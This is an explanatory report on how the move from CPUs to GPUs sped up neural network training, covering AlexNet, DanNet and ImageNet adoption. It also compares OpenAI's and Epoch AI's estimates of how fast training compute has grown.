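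A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained plain networks of up to 12 million weights on MNIST and achieved a record low error rate. They used a GTX 280 in a computer with a 2.66 GHz Core 2 Quad. The GPU ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the CPU, and the routine that distorts the training images 10 times as fast. The largest network took nearly five days to train on the GPU and would have taken about six months on the CPU.

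Cireşan and colleagues updated the weights after every image, and their GPU made up to 5 billion weight updates per second. Their CPU code was 40 times slower, at about 125 million. The Pentium 4 that Steinkraus and colleagues used, running MKL, processed 196 images per second with a network of 794,000 weights, or about 156 million updates per second. Tuned code on a single-core CPU in 2005 was therefore faster than the CPU code that Cireşan and colleagues ran on a newer four-core chip. Over the same five years, the rate on GPUs rose 21-fold, from about 230 million to 5 billion updates per second, because both the cards and the software improved.

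### The dispute over "100x"

In 2010, Lee and colleagues at Intel tested claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs. They chose 14 small programs, each the core of a larger application such as image filtering, sorting or pricing financial options, and ran them on a GTX 280 GPU and a quad-core Core i7-960 CPU. For each program, they either tuned the code for both chips themselves or took the best existing version. They left out the time for moving data to and from the card, which favours the GPU.

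On average the GPU was 2.5 times as fast, measured by the geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme results. The ordinary mean of the 14 ratios is about 3.6. The only program that gained more than tenfold detects collisions between objects in computer games. It ran 14.9 times as fast on the GPU because it could look up results with circuits made for textures. An image filter that computes many exponentials ran 5.7 times as fast, since the GPU also has special circuits for exponentials. Sorting was 1.25 times as fast on the CPU as on the GPU.

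For neural networks, matrix multiplication and convolution matter most. The GPU was 3.9 times as fast as the CPU in matrix multiplication (364 GFLOP/s against 94) and 2.8 times as fast in convolution. The gap in matrix multiplication was smaller than the roughly sixfold gap in peak throughput because the CPU reached 92% of its peak and the GPU about 59%.

Lee and colleagues blamed the larger claims mainly on poor CPU code and comparisons between badly matched chips. Using all four cores of the i7 made most programs three to four times as fast. Dividing the data into blocks that fit in the cache made sorting and searching another three to five times as fast. Earlier researchers had reported a 114-fold advantage for the GPU on one program, a fluid-flow simulation. After Lee and colleagues tuned both versions, the advantage was fivefold.

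Critics replied that the comparison was unfair to GPUs. Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms*, pointed out that the GPU had gone on sale in June 2008 and the CPU in October 2009. The CPU was also made with a newer process, 45 nanometres against the GPU's 65. The GPU was two years old when the study appeared. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, added that Intel had no fast GPU to sell and had ignored prices. A newer AMD card, the HD 5870, cost $390 against $570 for the CPU, and mrb estimated that it would do 16 times as much work per dollar. That estimate wrongly assumes that every program speeds up in proportion to peak throughput, including programs that wait on memory, and it leaves out the price of the CPU that a computer with a graphics card still needs.

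The speedup depended somewhat on the GPU's age. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) measured matrix multiplication at 1,221 GFLOP/s on an overclocked GTX 580. If the i7-2600K, a CPU released the same winter, also reached 92% of its peak, it would run at about 200 GFLOP/s. The GPU would then be about six times as fast, or a little less at its normal clock speed, compared with 3.9 times in the Intel study.

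Intel's interest in the outcome is a fair reason for caution, especially since Anderson and colleagues found that Lee and colleagues had not described their datasets in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Intel's interest matters least for matrix multiplication, because Lee and colleagues took the GPU code from Nvidia's own library and the speed agreed with independent measurements.

Anderson and colleagues' strongest reply was that chip designers and researchers in other fields need different comparisons. A chip designer comparing two processors needs well-tuned code on both, while a researcher in another field starts with an old program, usually one that runs on a single core, and wants to know how much faster the work will go after a rewrite. For that researcher, gains of 10- to 100-fold were real and common. Anderson and colleagues agreed that such figures don't show which chip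 is better, and that a rewrite for the CPU might also have brought a large gain.

### How far better CPU code could go

A few researchers measured the same GPU program against both plain and tuned CPU code. In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (2008), Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer did this for support vector machines, a classification method that competed with neural networks at the time. Their GPU classifier was 81 to 138 times as fast as LibSVM, a widely used CPU program, but only 5 to 24 times as fast as CPU code they wrote themselves.

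The most detailed evidence for neural networks comes from *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, 2011). The three Google engineers ran a trained speech-recognition network with about 29 million weights on a single CPU of a quad-core Xeon machine. Simple code took 3.89 seconds to process one second of speech. Rearranging the loops cut this to 3.09 seconds, and vector instructions cut it to 1.36. Storing most weights and outputs as 8-bit integers, and using instructions made for them, then cut the time to 0.47 seconds. Processing in batches of eight reduced it to 0.36 seconds.

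A Tesla C2070 GPU took 0.49 seconds when processing one example at a time, no faster than the 8-bit CPU code, but 0.02 seconds with batches of 128. The table compares plain and tuned CPU code across the four studies, using only floating-point versions.

| | GPU ÷ plain CPU code | GPU ÷ tuned CPU code |
|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 1,000 hidden units | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues | 3.1–4.1 | about 1.3 |
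| Catanzaro and colleagues | 81–138 | 5–24 |
| Vanhoucke and colleagues, one example at a time | 8 | 2.8 |
| Vanhoucke and colleagues, batches of 128 on the GPU | 195 | 68 |

The last figure is high partly because the CPU program seems to have used only one core. If it had split the work perfectly across four cores, the GPU would have been 17 times as fast.

Vanhoucke and colleagues wrote that their methods would extend readily to training. This is plausible for the loops and vector instructions, which together made the program 2.9 times as fast, but doubtful for the 8-bit integers, because Steinkraus and colleagues had found even 24-bit numbers too imprecise for updating weights. A researcher training networks on a CPU could therefore expect this kind of tuning to make training about three times as fast, plus any gain from using the other cores.

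### Google's CPU cluster and a GPU cluster

The other way to get more compute was to use many CPUs together. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network with one billion connections on 10 million images from the internet. The network learned to detect faces even though the images had no labels. Training took three days on 1,000 of Google's machines, with a total of 16,000 CPU cores.

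Coates and colleagues repeated the experiment with a very similar network of 1.8 billion weights and also found units that responded to faces. Each of their machines held four GTX 680 GPUs. They reported that three machines could train a network with a billion weights in a couple of days, and they used 16 machines to train one with 11 billion weights in about three days.

| | Google | Coates and colleagues |
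|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1 billion or more |
| Time | 3 days | a couple of days |

Coates and colleagues gave no prices, but they called the expense of Google's approach "overwhelming" and said their own was drastically lower. The number of machines in each system allows a rough comparison. Even if a machine with four GPUs cost ten times as much as one of Google's machines, the hardware for the GPU system would have cost about a 30th as much as Google's.

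The ratio of 1,300 CPU cores to one GPU overstates how much faster a GPU was than a CPU core. In the main steps of training, a GTX 680 ran at 700 to 900 GFLOP/s, so 12 of them could do about 10,000 GFLOP/s. If Google's cores ran at 2.5 GHz and did eight operations per cycle, their combined peak was 320,000 GFLOP/s. If the two systems did similar amounts of arithmetic in similar times, Google's cluster used only about 3% of its peak.

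Communication is a likely reason. Coates and colleagues estimated that sending the weights of a neural network a quarter that size to another machine over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds, while a GPU's arithmetic for each image takes only milliseconds. They connected their machines with InfiniBand, which is much faster than Ethernet, and gave each GPU its own region of the image, so the GPUs mostly exchanged data along the borders between regions. Using only three machines also left far less to coordinate.

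Their GPU code also needed tuning. The first version reached 300 GFLOP/s on chips capable of more than 1,000. Each unit in this type of network has its own weights for a small window of the image, which leads to slow calculations on sparse matrices. Coates and colleagues changed the network slightly so that blocks of neighbouring units shared a window. They could then use ordinary matrix multiplication, which ran more than twice as fast.

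### The gain from switching

The speedup a researcher got by moving to a GPU around 2010 was the product of a hardware gain and a software gain. The best evidence for the hardware gain comes from matrix multiplication with tuned code on both the CPU and the GPU. On that task, the GPU was about four times as fast as a quad-core CPU in the Intel study, and about six times as fast for chips of the same age. Against a dual-core CPU, the GPU was 13 to 16 times as fast on the two smaller networks of Raina and colleagues.

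The software part of the speedup depends on the CPU program the researcher replaced. A tuned library or careful use of vector instructions made CPU code two to three times as fast, and using all the cores of a quad-core chip made it another three to four times as fast. A program that did neither ran at a sixth to a twelfth of the speed the CPU could reach. Researchers who moved to a GPU recovered this lost speed because they had to make their programs parallel and could use Nvidia's tuned matrix library.

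| Starting point | Hardware | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned code, quad-core CPU | 4–6 | 1 | 4–6 |
| Tuned code, dual-core CPU | 13–16 | 1 | 13–16 |
| Plain code on one core of a quad-core CPU | 4–6 | 6–12 | 24–72 |

A reasonable range for the total gain is therefore 4- to 70-fold, of which hardware accounts for 4- to 16-fold. The 40-fold gain of Cireşan and colleagues fits the last row. Krizhevsky's figures are above this range, but they are for single steps of the calculation and are relative to unusually slow CPU code. Many researchers probably used a matrix library and did little other tuning, which would put a typical gain between 10- and 50-fold. Vanhoucke and colleagues, who had reason to be sceptical of GPUs, gave 5- to 50-fold as the usual speedup for large matrix calculations.

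The software and hardware parts of the speedup are both one-time gains, and a researcher could have had the software part without buying a GPU. The size of the hardware part depended on when the researcher switched. Compared with tuned CPU code, GPUs were at most about 1.5 times as fast in 2005 and 2006, and about six times as fast by the winter of 2010. Some of that increase came from CUDA, which let programmers use more of each chip, and some came from GPUs improving faster than CPUs.

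## What AlexNet did and what followed from it

Around 2010, moving a neural network from a CPU to a GPU typically made training 10 to 50 times as fast, but few researchers had made the move. Histories of the switch to GPUs usually start with AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Peddie (2026), for example, writes in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* that researchers trained neural networks on GPUs in 2010 and 2011, and that GPUs became the standard for AI training with AlexNet in 2012. Epoch AI prefers 2010 as the start of the new era, because other GPU-trained networks had set records and won contests before AlexNet.

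### The network and its two graphics cards

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto for the ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web. The yearly challenge used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2017) describes the network. It is a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue and epilogue.

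AlexNet takes in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through eight layers. The first five are convolutional, and the other three are fully connected, meaning that each output depends on all the layer's inputs. The last layer gives a probability for each category. The network has about 60 million weights, and the layer sizes in the paper show how differently the two kinds of layer use a computer:

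| | Weights | Outputs per image | Multiply-add pairs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 650,000 | 666 million |
| Three fully connected layers | 58.6 million | 9,200 | 59 million |

The convolutional layers hold 4% of the weights but do 92% of the arithmetic, because they use each weight at many positions.

Krizhevsky and colleagues used a version of the GTX 580 with 3 GB of memory, twice as much as the standard card. They found that 1.2 million images were enough to train networks too big for one card, so they split AlexNet across two cards, putting half of each layer's filters or units on each card.

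The weights were probably not the obstacle, since Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a version with about the same number of weights on one card. That version had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, which produce nearly all the outputs that must be stored in memory for each batch of 128 images. By a simple count, the full network needs about 0.7 GB for the weights and the values used to update them, and another 0.7 GB for the outputs and their gradients. Intermediate steps between layers and working space must have taken up much of the rest, but the paper gives no breakdown.

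Sending data between the cards takes time, so Krizhevsky and colleagues let them exchange results only at certain layers. The third layer and the fully connected layers use the previous layer's outputs from both cards. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers use only outputs from their own card, which halves the arithmetic in those layers. If they used outputs from both cards, the forward pass would take 1.14 billion multiply-add pairs per image instead of 0.72 billion.

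### The result

The challenge ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. The AlexNet team scored 15.3% and the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, 26.2%. The 2010 and 2011 winners had scored 28.2% and 25.8%. The runner-up and both earlier winners used hand-designed methods to describe each image, then trained a fairly simple classifier on the descriptions.

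The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on all 15 million images in ImageNet. The five networks trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 16.4% when averaged, and a single one had 18.2%. One network therefore accounts for 8 of the 10.9 percentage points between first and second place.

The two-card network's top-5 error was only 1.2 percentage points lower than that of the one-card version. If the difference was the same on the 2012 test images, a single one-card network would have had an error of about 19.4% and still won easily.

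Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate were the main limits on the network's size. Their results had improved whenever they made the network larger and trained it longer. They expected further improvement "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

### How much compute AlexNet took

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. Counting operations, with 90 passes through the data, gives

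1.2 million images × 90 × 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI reports 4.7 × 10¹⁷, which is what the formula gives with the 0.72 billion pairs calculated from the layer sizes. Training took five to six days, so the estimate from GPU time is

2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 33% utilisation ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The operation count does not depend on an assumed utilisation, so it can be used to check the 33% figure. At full speed, the two cards would have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in 5.5 days. They did 4.7 × 10¹⁷, or 31% of that, an average of about 490 GFLOP/s per card.

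This total is for one network. The five networks trained only on the contest's images took about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP together, and the two trained on the larger collection added to that. Krizhevsky also trained many earlier versions. He spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an article for the Computer History Museum. Datasets that count only a model's final training run leave out this additional compute.

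AlexNet's training time on an i7-2600K CPU would have depended on how much of the chip's peak of 218 GFLOP/s the program could use.

| Assumed speed of the CPU program | GFLOP/s | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned matrix multiplication, 92% of peak | 200 | 27 days |
| AlexNet's utilisation on GPUs, 31% | 68 | 80 days |
| OpenAI's usual figure for CPUs, 17% | 37 | 147 days |
| Plain code on one core, a twelfth of the tuned speed | 17 | 326 days |

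The estimate of 27 days is a lower limit, since no real training program spends all its time on ideal matrix multiplications. Three to five months is more realistic, compared with 5.5 days on the two GPUs. In the year Krizhevsky spent making adjustments, his GPUs could have completed up to 66 full training runs, while one CPU would have completed between two and four. A laboratory with many computers could have tried several versions at once, but would still have waited months to learn whether any worked.

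### What the result depended on

A GPU shortens training but has almost no effect on the accuracy of a given network. AlexNet's accuracy came from training a large network on a large dataset, which required other methods as well as GPUs.

AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most earlier networks used S-shaped functions, which level off for large inputs and slow learning. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% in a sixth of the passes through the training data that the older functions needed. That speedup is about as large as the one from using a GPU instead of running tuned code on a quad-core CPU. If AlexNet gained as much from ReLUs, training it without them on the same two GPUs would have taken about a month.

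The network was also large enough to overfit, which means learning peculiarities of the training images that do not help with new ones. To reduce this, Krizhevsky and colleagues used dropout, setting a random half of the outputs in two of the fully connected layers to zero for each training example. Dropout roughly doubled the amount of training needed, so part of the speed gained from GPUs went into making the network more accurate. They also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs. Without these, they wrote, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks. The CPU prepared the altered images while the GPUs trained on the previous batch.

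Even with these methods, the network needed far more labelled images than most earlier datasets contained. In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Hsu argues more broadly that deep networks, large datasets and GPUs each needed the other two. The ReLU test and the one-card comparison support part of Hsu's argument, but no experiment measured how good a network the team could have trained in a year using only CPUs. Given the training times above, they would probably have settled for a much smaller network.

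### The case for 2010

Epoch AI argues that none of the features people associate with AlexNet were new in 2012. Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2005, as experiments by Steinkraus and colleagues show. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* lists four earlier papers on convolutional networks trained on GPUs, from 2006, 2009, 2010 and 2011, although the programs behind the first three were less flexible. In 2011, the year before AlexNet entered the ImageNet challenge, a team from the University of Amsterdam won the contest's object-location task with a support vector machine trained on a GPU.

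Earlier networks had been as large or as deep as AlexNet. Raina and colleagues trained one with 100 million weights in 2009, and Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers. But the number of weights is a poor guide to training compute. Cireşan and colleagues reported more than 10¹⁵ weight updates for each of their 2010 networks. At six operations per weight for each example, this is at least 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Five days at their top speed would come to 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. AlexNet took roughly 35 to 80 times as much compute as these two estimates.

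The best evidence for an earlier date is a series of contest wins by Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, with a GPU-trained convolutional network now known as DanNet. The laboratory's own account, *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, lists four:

| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| May 2011 | Chinese handwriting |
| August 2011 | Traffic signs |
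| March 2012 | Dividing images into regions |
| September 2012 | Finding objects in large images (dividing cells in breast tissue) |

According to *Deep Learning with GPUs*, a talk by the Nvidia engineer Milakov, DanNet had an error rate of 0.56% in the traffic-sign contest, compared with 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the next-best program. That program was also a convolutional network. The best entry that wasn't a convolutional network had an error rate of 3.86%.

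*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) described networks trained on GPUs seven months before AlexNet's win. Its traffic-sign system averages 25 networks and took 37 hours to train on four GPUs, or 148 GPU-hours, compared with 264 for a single AlexNet. Cireşan and colleagues also trained a network on 939,000 images of Chinese characters, which took 3.4 hours per epoch on a GPU. On a CPU, the forward pass alone took 27 hours per epoch, and the backward pass would bring the total to about 81 hours, 24 times as long. They estimated that training on a CPU would have taken more than a year.

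Speech recognition had also begun to change. Epoch AI cites a 2009 workshop on deep learning for speech, organised by Deng, Yu and Hinton, and a 2012 paper in which four leading speech laboratories agreed that deep networks would bring major advances. Hsu writes that Hinton's students first succeeded with GPU-trained networks in speech, before they turned to images.

From this, Epoch AI concludes that the use of GPUs to train large machine-learning models was "already common" in 2010. OpenAI, however, writes that using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012. Epoch AI's examples show that several groups had switched to GPUs and got excellent results, but not how many others had followed them. OpenAI gives no count either. The entries to the ImageNet challenge provide one, at least for researchers in image recognition.

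### The case for 2012

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, calls 2012 a turning point and lists each year's teams. The GPU shares below come from Milakov.

| Year | Teams | Best top-5 error | Teams using GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | not given |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | not given |
| 2012 | 6 | 15.3% | 15% |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | 83% |
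| 2014 | 36 | 7% | 95% |

Based on the organisers' team counts, these shares correspond to about one team in 2012, 20 in 2013 and 34 in 2014. Nvidia had an interest in high numbers and helped to produce them, reporting in 2015 that it had provided hardware for the past two years to teams that needed GPUs (Nvidia, 2015). A 2014 announcement in insideHPC's *NVIDIA “Drop-In” Software Simplifies Acceleration of Deep Learning Applications* gives a similar share for that year, over 90%, but it is not independent evidence. The organisers provide independent evidence in their own account, where they write that the vast majority of entries in 2013 and almost all teams in 2014 used convolutional networks, whereas five of the six teams in 2012 used other methods.

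Part of the increase came from new entrants rather than from teams changing their methods. In 2013 the organisers added a task of finding every object in an image, and at least six teams entered only that task. Some established teams did switch. The University of Amsterdam and Oxford's Visual Geometry Group had entered in 2012 with hand-designed image descriptions, and in 2014 the Oxford group trained VGG, one of the best-known convolutional networks of the period. At least four teams in the organisers' table for 2013 cite the AlexNet paper as a source for their method.

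AlexNet persuaded researchers when DanNet had not, which Hsu attributes to DanNet having won on smaller datasets. This is true of the traffic signs, with about 27,000 training images, but the Chinese character dataset that Cireşan and colleagues used had nearly as many images as ImageNet and almost four times as many categories, at 3,755. The character images were much simpler, however. They were grey and measured 48 × 48 pixels, while AlexNet's inputs were in colour, had 22 times as many pixels, and showed objects against natural backgrounds. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their prologue that many vision researchers believed recognising objects in such photographs required carefully hand-designed methods. DanNet's success with printed signs and handwriting did little to challenge that belief.

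The size of the margin is a weaker explanation. AlexNet won by 10.9 percentage points, while the winning error had fallen by only 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011. But DanNet had a larger lead relative to its runner-up. It made a third as many errors on traffic signs as the next program, while AlexNet made a little under 60% as many errors as its nearest rival. AlexNet's margin impressed people because many of the best vision groups had competed in the same contest and made little progress. Rob Fergus, a vision researcher at New York University, called it "a big surprise", according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They’re Seeing*. Even so, Hsu writes, veteran researchers remained unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012.

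Krizhevsky and colleagues also published their GPU code, cuda-convnet, which carried out convolutions and the other operations of training. Other researchers could therefore try the method without writing and tuning their own GPU programs, which had been a large part of the work of switching to GPUs. Later software made this even easier. By September 2014, researchers at Berkeley had added cuDNN, Nvidia's tuned routines for neural networks, to Caffe, a widely used program for training them.

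Schmidhuber has claimed some of the credit for his laboratory, writing in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google adopted its GPU networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite the laboratory's work and describe their two-card design as somewhat similar to it. But according to Hsu, Hinton's students at Toronto had begun to train networks for images and speech on GPUs by the late 2000s, before DanNet's first win in 2011, so they did not need DanNet for the idea of using GPUs.

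### What AlexNet started

By 2010, a few groups were training competitive networks on GPUs, and speech researchers were starting to take deep networks seriously. In image recognition, most researchers switched to GPU training only after AlexNet, within about two years. GPU training had begun before AlexNet, but AlexNet probably brought forward its wide adoption. DanNet's wins and the progress in speech make it likely that GPUs would have spread anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

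AlexNet showed that two graphics cards made for video games could train a record-setting network in under a week. Krizhevsky and colleagues published no CPU comparison, so the result does not show how much faster GPUs were than CPUs. The practical lesson was that almost any laboratory could buy the hardware needed to train such a network. In the same year, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train its network on internet images, which few universities could have matched.

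Switching to GPUs gave each group a one-time gain, and by 2014 almost every team in the contest had switched. Further growth in the compute used to train their models had to come from elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that a network Zeiler and Fergus described in 2013, which trained for 12 days on a single GTX 580, took about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, hardly more than AlexNet. It estimates that VGG, in 2014, took 18 times as much as AlexNet. VGG's developers used twice as many GPUs as AlexNet's, each with 3.2 times the peak throughput, and ran them 2.7 times as long.

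## When the growth of training compute sped up, and by how much

OpenAI and Epoch AI have measured the growth of training compute by collecting compute estimates for well-known models and fitting lines to them. Their estimates of the recent doubling time range from 3.4 to about 10 months, depending on which models and years they include, but all are much shorter than the doubling time of about 20 months in earlier decades. This suggests that the switch to GPUs did not bring only a one-time gain, since growth should then have slowed again after about 2014.

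### Which models the datasets contain

OpenAI's 2018 analysis covers 15 systems. OpenAI included a result only if it was relatively well known, it used a lot of compute for its time, and its developers had published enough information for an estimate, according to the original chart caption preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). In 2019 OpenAI added ten older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959.

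For its 2022 survey, Epoch AI collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to learn from data, have experimental results and improve on earlier systems. Each also needed some sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical influence or use in a notable product. Papers from 2020 onwards had little time to collect citations, so Epoch AI used its judgement to choose among them. It then left out five systems trained with far less compute than others of their time, many of them from new fields such as poker.

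The database has since grown to 3,731 models, but Epoch AI has a compute figure for only 1,429 of them, or 38%. The rules for including a model have also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the citation threshold is now 5,000, and a model can also qualify if its training cost at least $1 million. Few early models could have cost that much, so the cost rule adds mostly recent models with high compute, which probably makes growth look a little faster.

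Developers of recent models often publish neither the number of operations nor the hardware they used. In some of these cases, Epoch AI estimates the compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, and reads off how much a model with a given score probably needed. It also grades its confidence in each record. With 90% probability, the true compute should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for the best-documented models, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the most speculative. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, is in the speculative grade.

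### From compute estimates to a doubling time

Steady percentage growth gives a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a factor of ten. Researchers therefore fit

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

The slope b is the number of factors of ten per year, and

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / b ≈ 3.6 / b

A slope of 0.63, for example, means a doubling every 5.7 months. To measure a slope's uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the fit 1,000 times on random draws from its list, in which some models appear more than once and others not at all. It also multiplies each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for estimation error. The 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

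Compute estimates for old models may be off by a factor of ten, but over a long period this has little effect on the estimated doubling time. Epoch AI's trend line for the years before 2010 rises from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP over 58 years. If the estimates were ten times too high at one end and ten times too low at the other, the doubling time would still be between 18 and 27 months.

### The estimates up to 2022

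| | Period | Models | Doubling time, months | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 | not given | 11.5× |
| OpenAI, 2019 | 1959–2012 | 10 | about 24 | not given | 1.4× |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5× |
| Epoch AI, 2022, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2022, large-scale models | late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3× |

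Large-scale models are those with unusually high compute for their time, and regular-scale models are the rest.

The row for regular-scale models seems to combine two different fits. Epoch AI gives 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP as the end of this trend line. But if compute started at 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010 and doubled every 5.7 months, it would reach that level after about five and a half years and be near 3 × 10²² FLOP by 2022. For the 77 regular-scale models from 2010 onward in the paper's more detailed table, the doubling time is 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.1 to 6.2. The wider interval of 4.3 to 9.0 probably comes from a fit that stopped around 2016, so the narrower one is a better guide to the whole period.

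### Why OpenAI found 3.4 months and Epoch AI 5.7

To compare its result with OpenAI's, Epoch AI repeated its analysis for the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, shogi and Go. OpenAI had studied roughly the same period.

| | All models: doubling time, months | Regular-scale models: doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (31 models) | 4.5 (24 models) |
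| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (62 models) | 4.2 (47 models) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (93 models) | 5.7 (72 models) |

Epoch AI used twice as many models as OpenAI and got almost the same estimate for the same years. OpenAI's small sample therefore did not shift its estimate much, but it did leave the estimate very uncertain. Even with Epoch AI's 31 models, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes 5.7 months.

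Mixing the two groups of models explains part of the difference. Several very large models appeared near the end of OpenAI's period and made the trend steeper. Without them, the doubling time rises from 3.7 to 4.5 months. Epoch AI prefers this explanation, but its own figures suggest that the length of the period matters more. Over the full period, the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without the large models.

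Growth over the full period is slower than in either half because the line fitted to the second half starts below the end of the first. The line for all models up to December 2017 ends at 10²¹ FLOP, and the one for later models starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, 20 times lower. Slopes measured over four or five years therefore depend heavily on which models fall near the ends of that period.

Estimates of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, differ by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI's chart put it at 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, or about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰. The lower estimate probably covers only the updates to the network, not the games the program played against itself to produce training data, which took most of the compute. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, compute doubled every 3.3 months by OpenAI's estimate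 and every 5.8 months by Epoch AI's.

Despite the revision, training compute for the largest models did grow at about the pace OpenAI measured until 2016, but that pace did not last. Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. That estimate is also rough. OpenAI estimated the compute for a research version from its hardware. The production version used far more data, so OpenAI multiplied by about 32, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 100. A factor of 10 would give a doubling time of 4.0 months, and a factor of 100 would give 3.1 months.

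### The large-scale trend

In its 2022 survey, Epoch AI proposed that a separate trend in training compute began in late 2015 with AlphaGo. Companies with large budgets trained the models in this group, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of their time. Their compute doubled only every 9.9 months.

Epoch AI first picked the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a rule that would reproduce the choice. The rule selects models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time, measured on a logarithmic scale. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 enlarges the group from 20 to 32 models but lengthens its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. Splitting the period changes the doubling time much more. It was 3.0 months for the seven large-scale models up to December 2017 and 8.7 months for the 15 after that, so early growth was much faster than the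 average for the whole period. Epoch AI wrote that it was not confident in the division into two groups.

Later models lie well above the slow trend. If large-scale compute had kept doubling every 9.9 months, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took ten times as much. xAI's language model Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 35 times the trend value for that date. Both were among the largest models of their day, so one would expect them to lie above a line through the middle of the group, but not by a growing factor.

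New data have also narrowed the gap that made the large-scale group look separate. The current list includes SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014 that used an estimated 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is nearly as much as the 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP used by the first AlphaGo program ten months later. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI replaced the large-scale group with a simpler category, "frontier models", defined as the ten models with the most training compute at any given time.

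### Growth up to 2026

The 2024 update used 333 compute estimates, over three times as many as the 2022 survey had for the years since 2010. The table shows its main results and two later ones, with 90% intervals, which are somewhat narrower than 95% intervals from the same data would be.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 | 5.9 |
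| Notable | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2 | 5.4 |
| Frontier (top ten) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 | 5.0 |
| Frontier (top ten) | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 | 5.8 |
| Frontier language models (top five) | 2020 to November 2026 | 5× | 4–6 | 5.2 |

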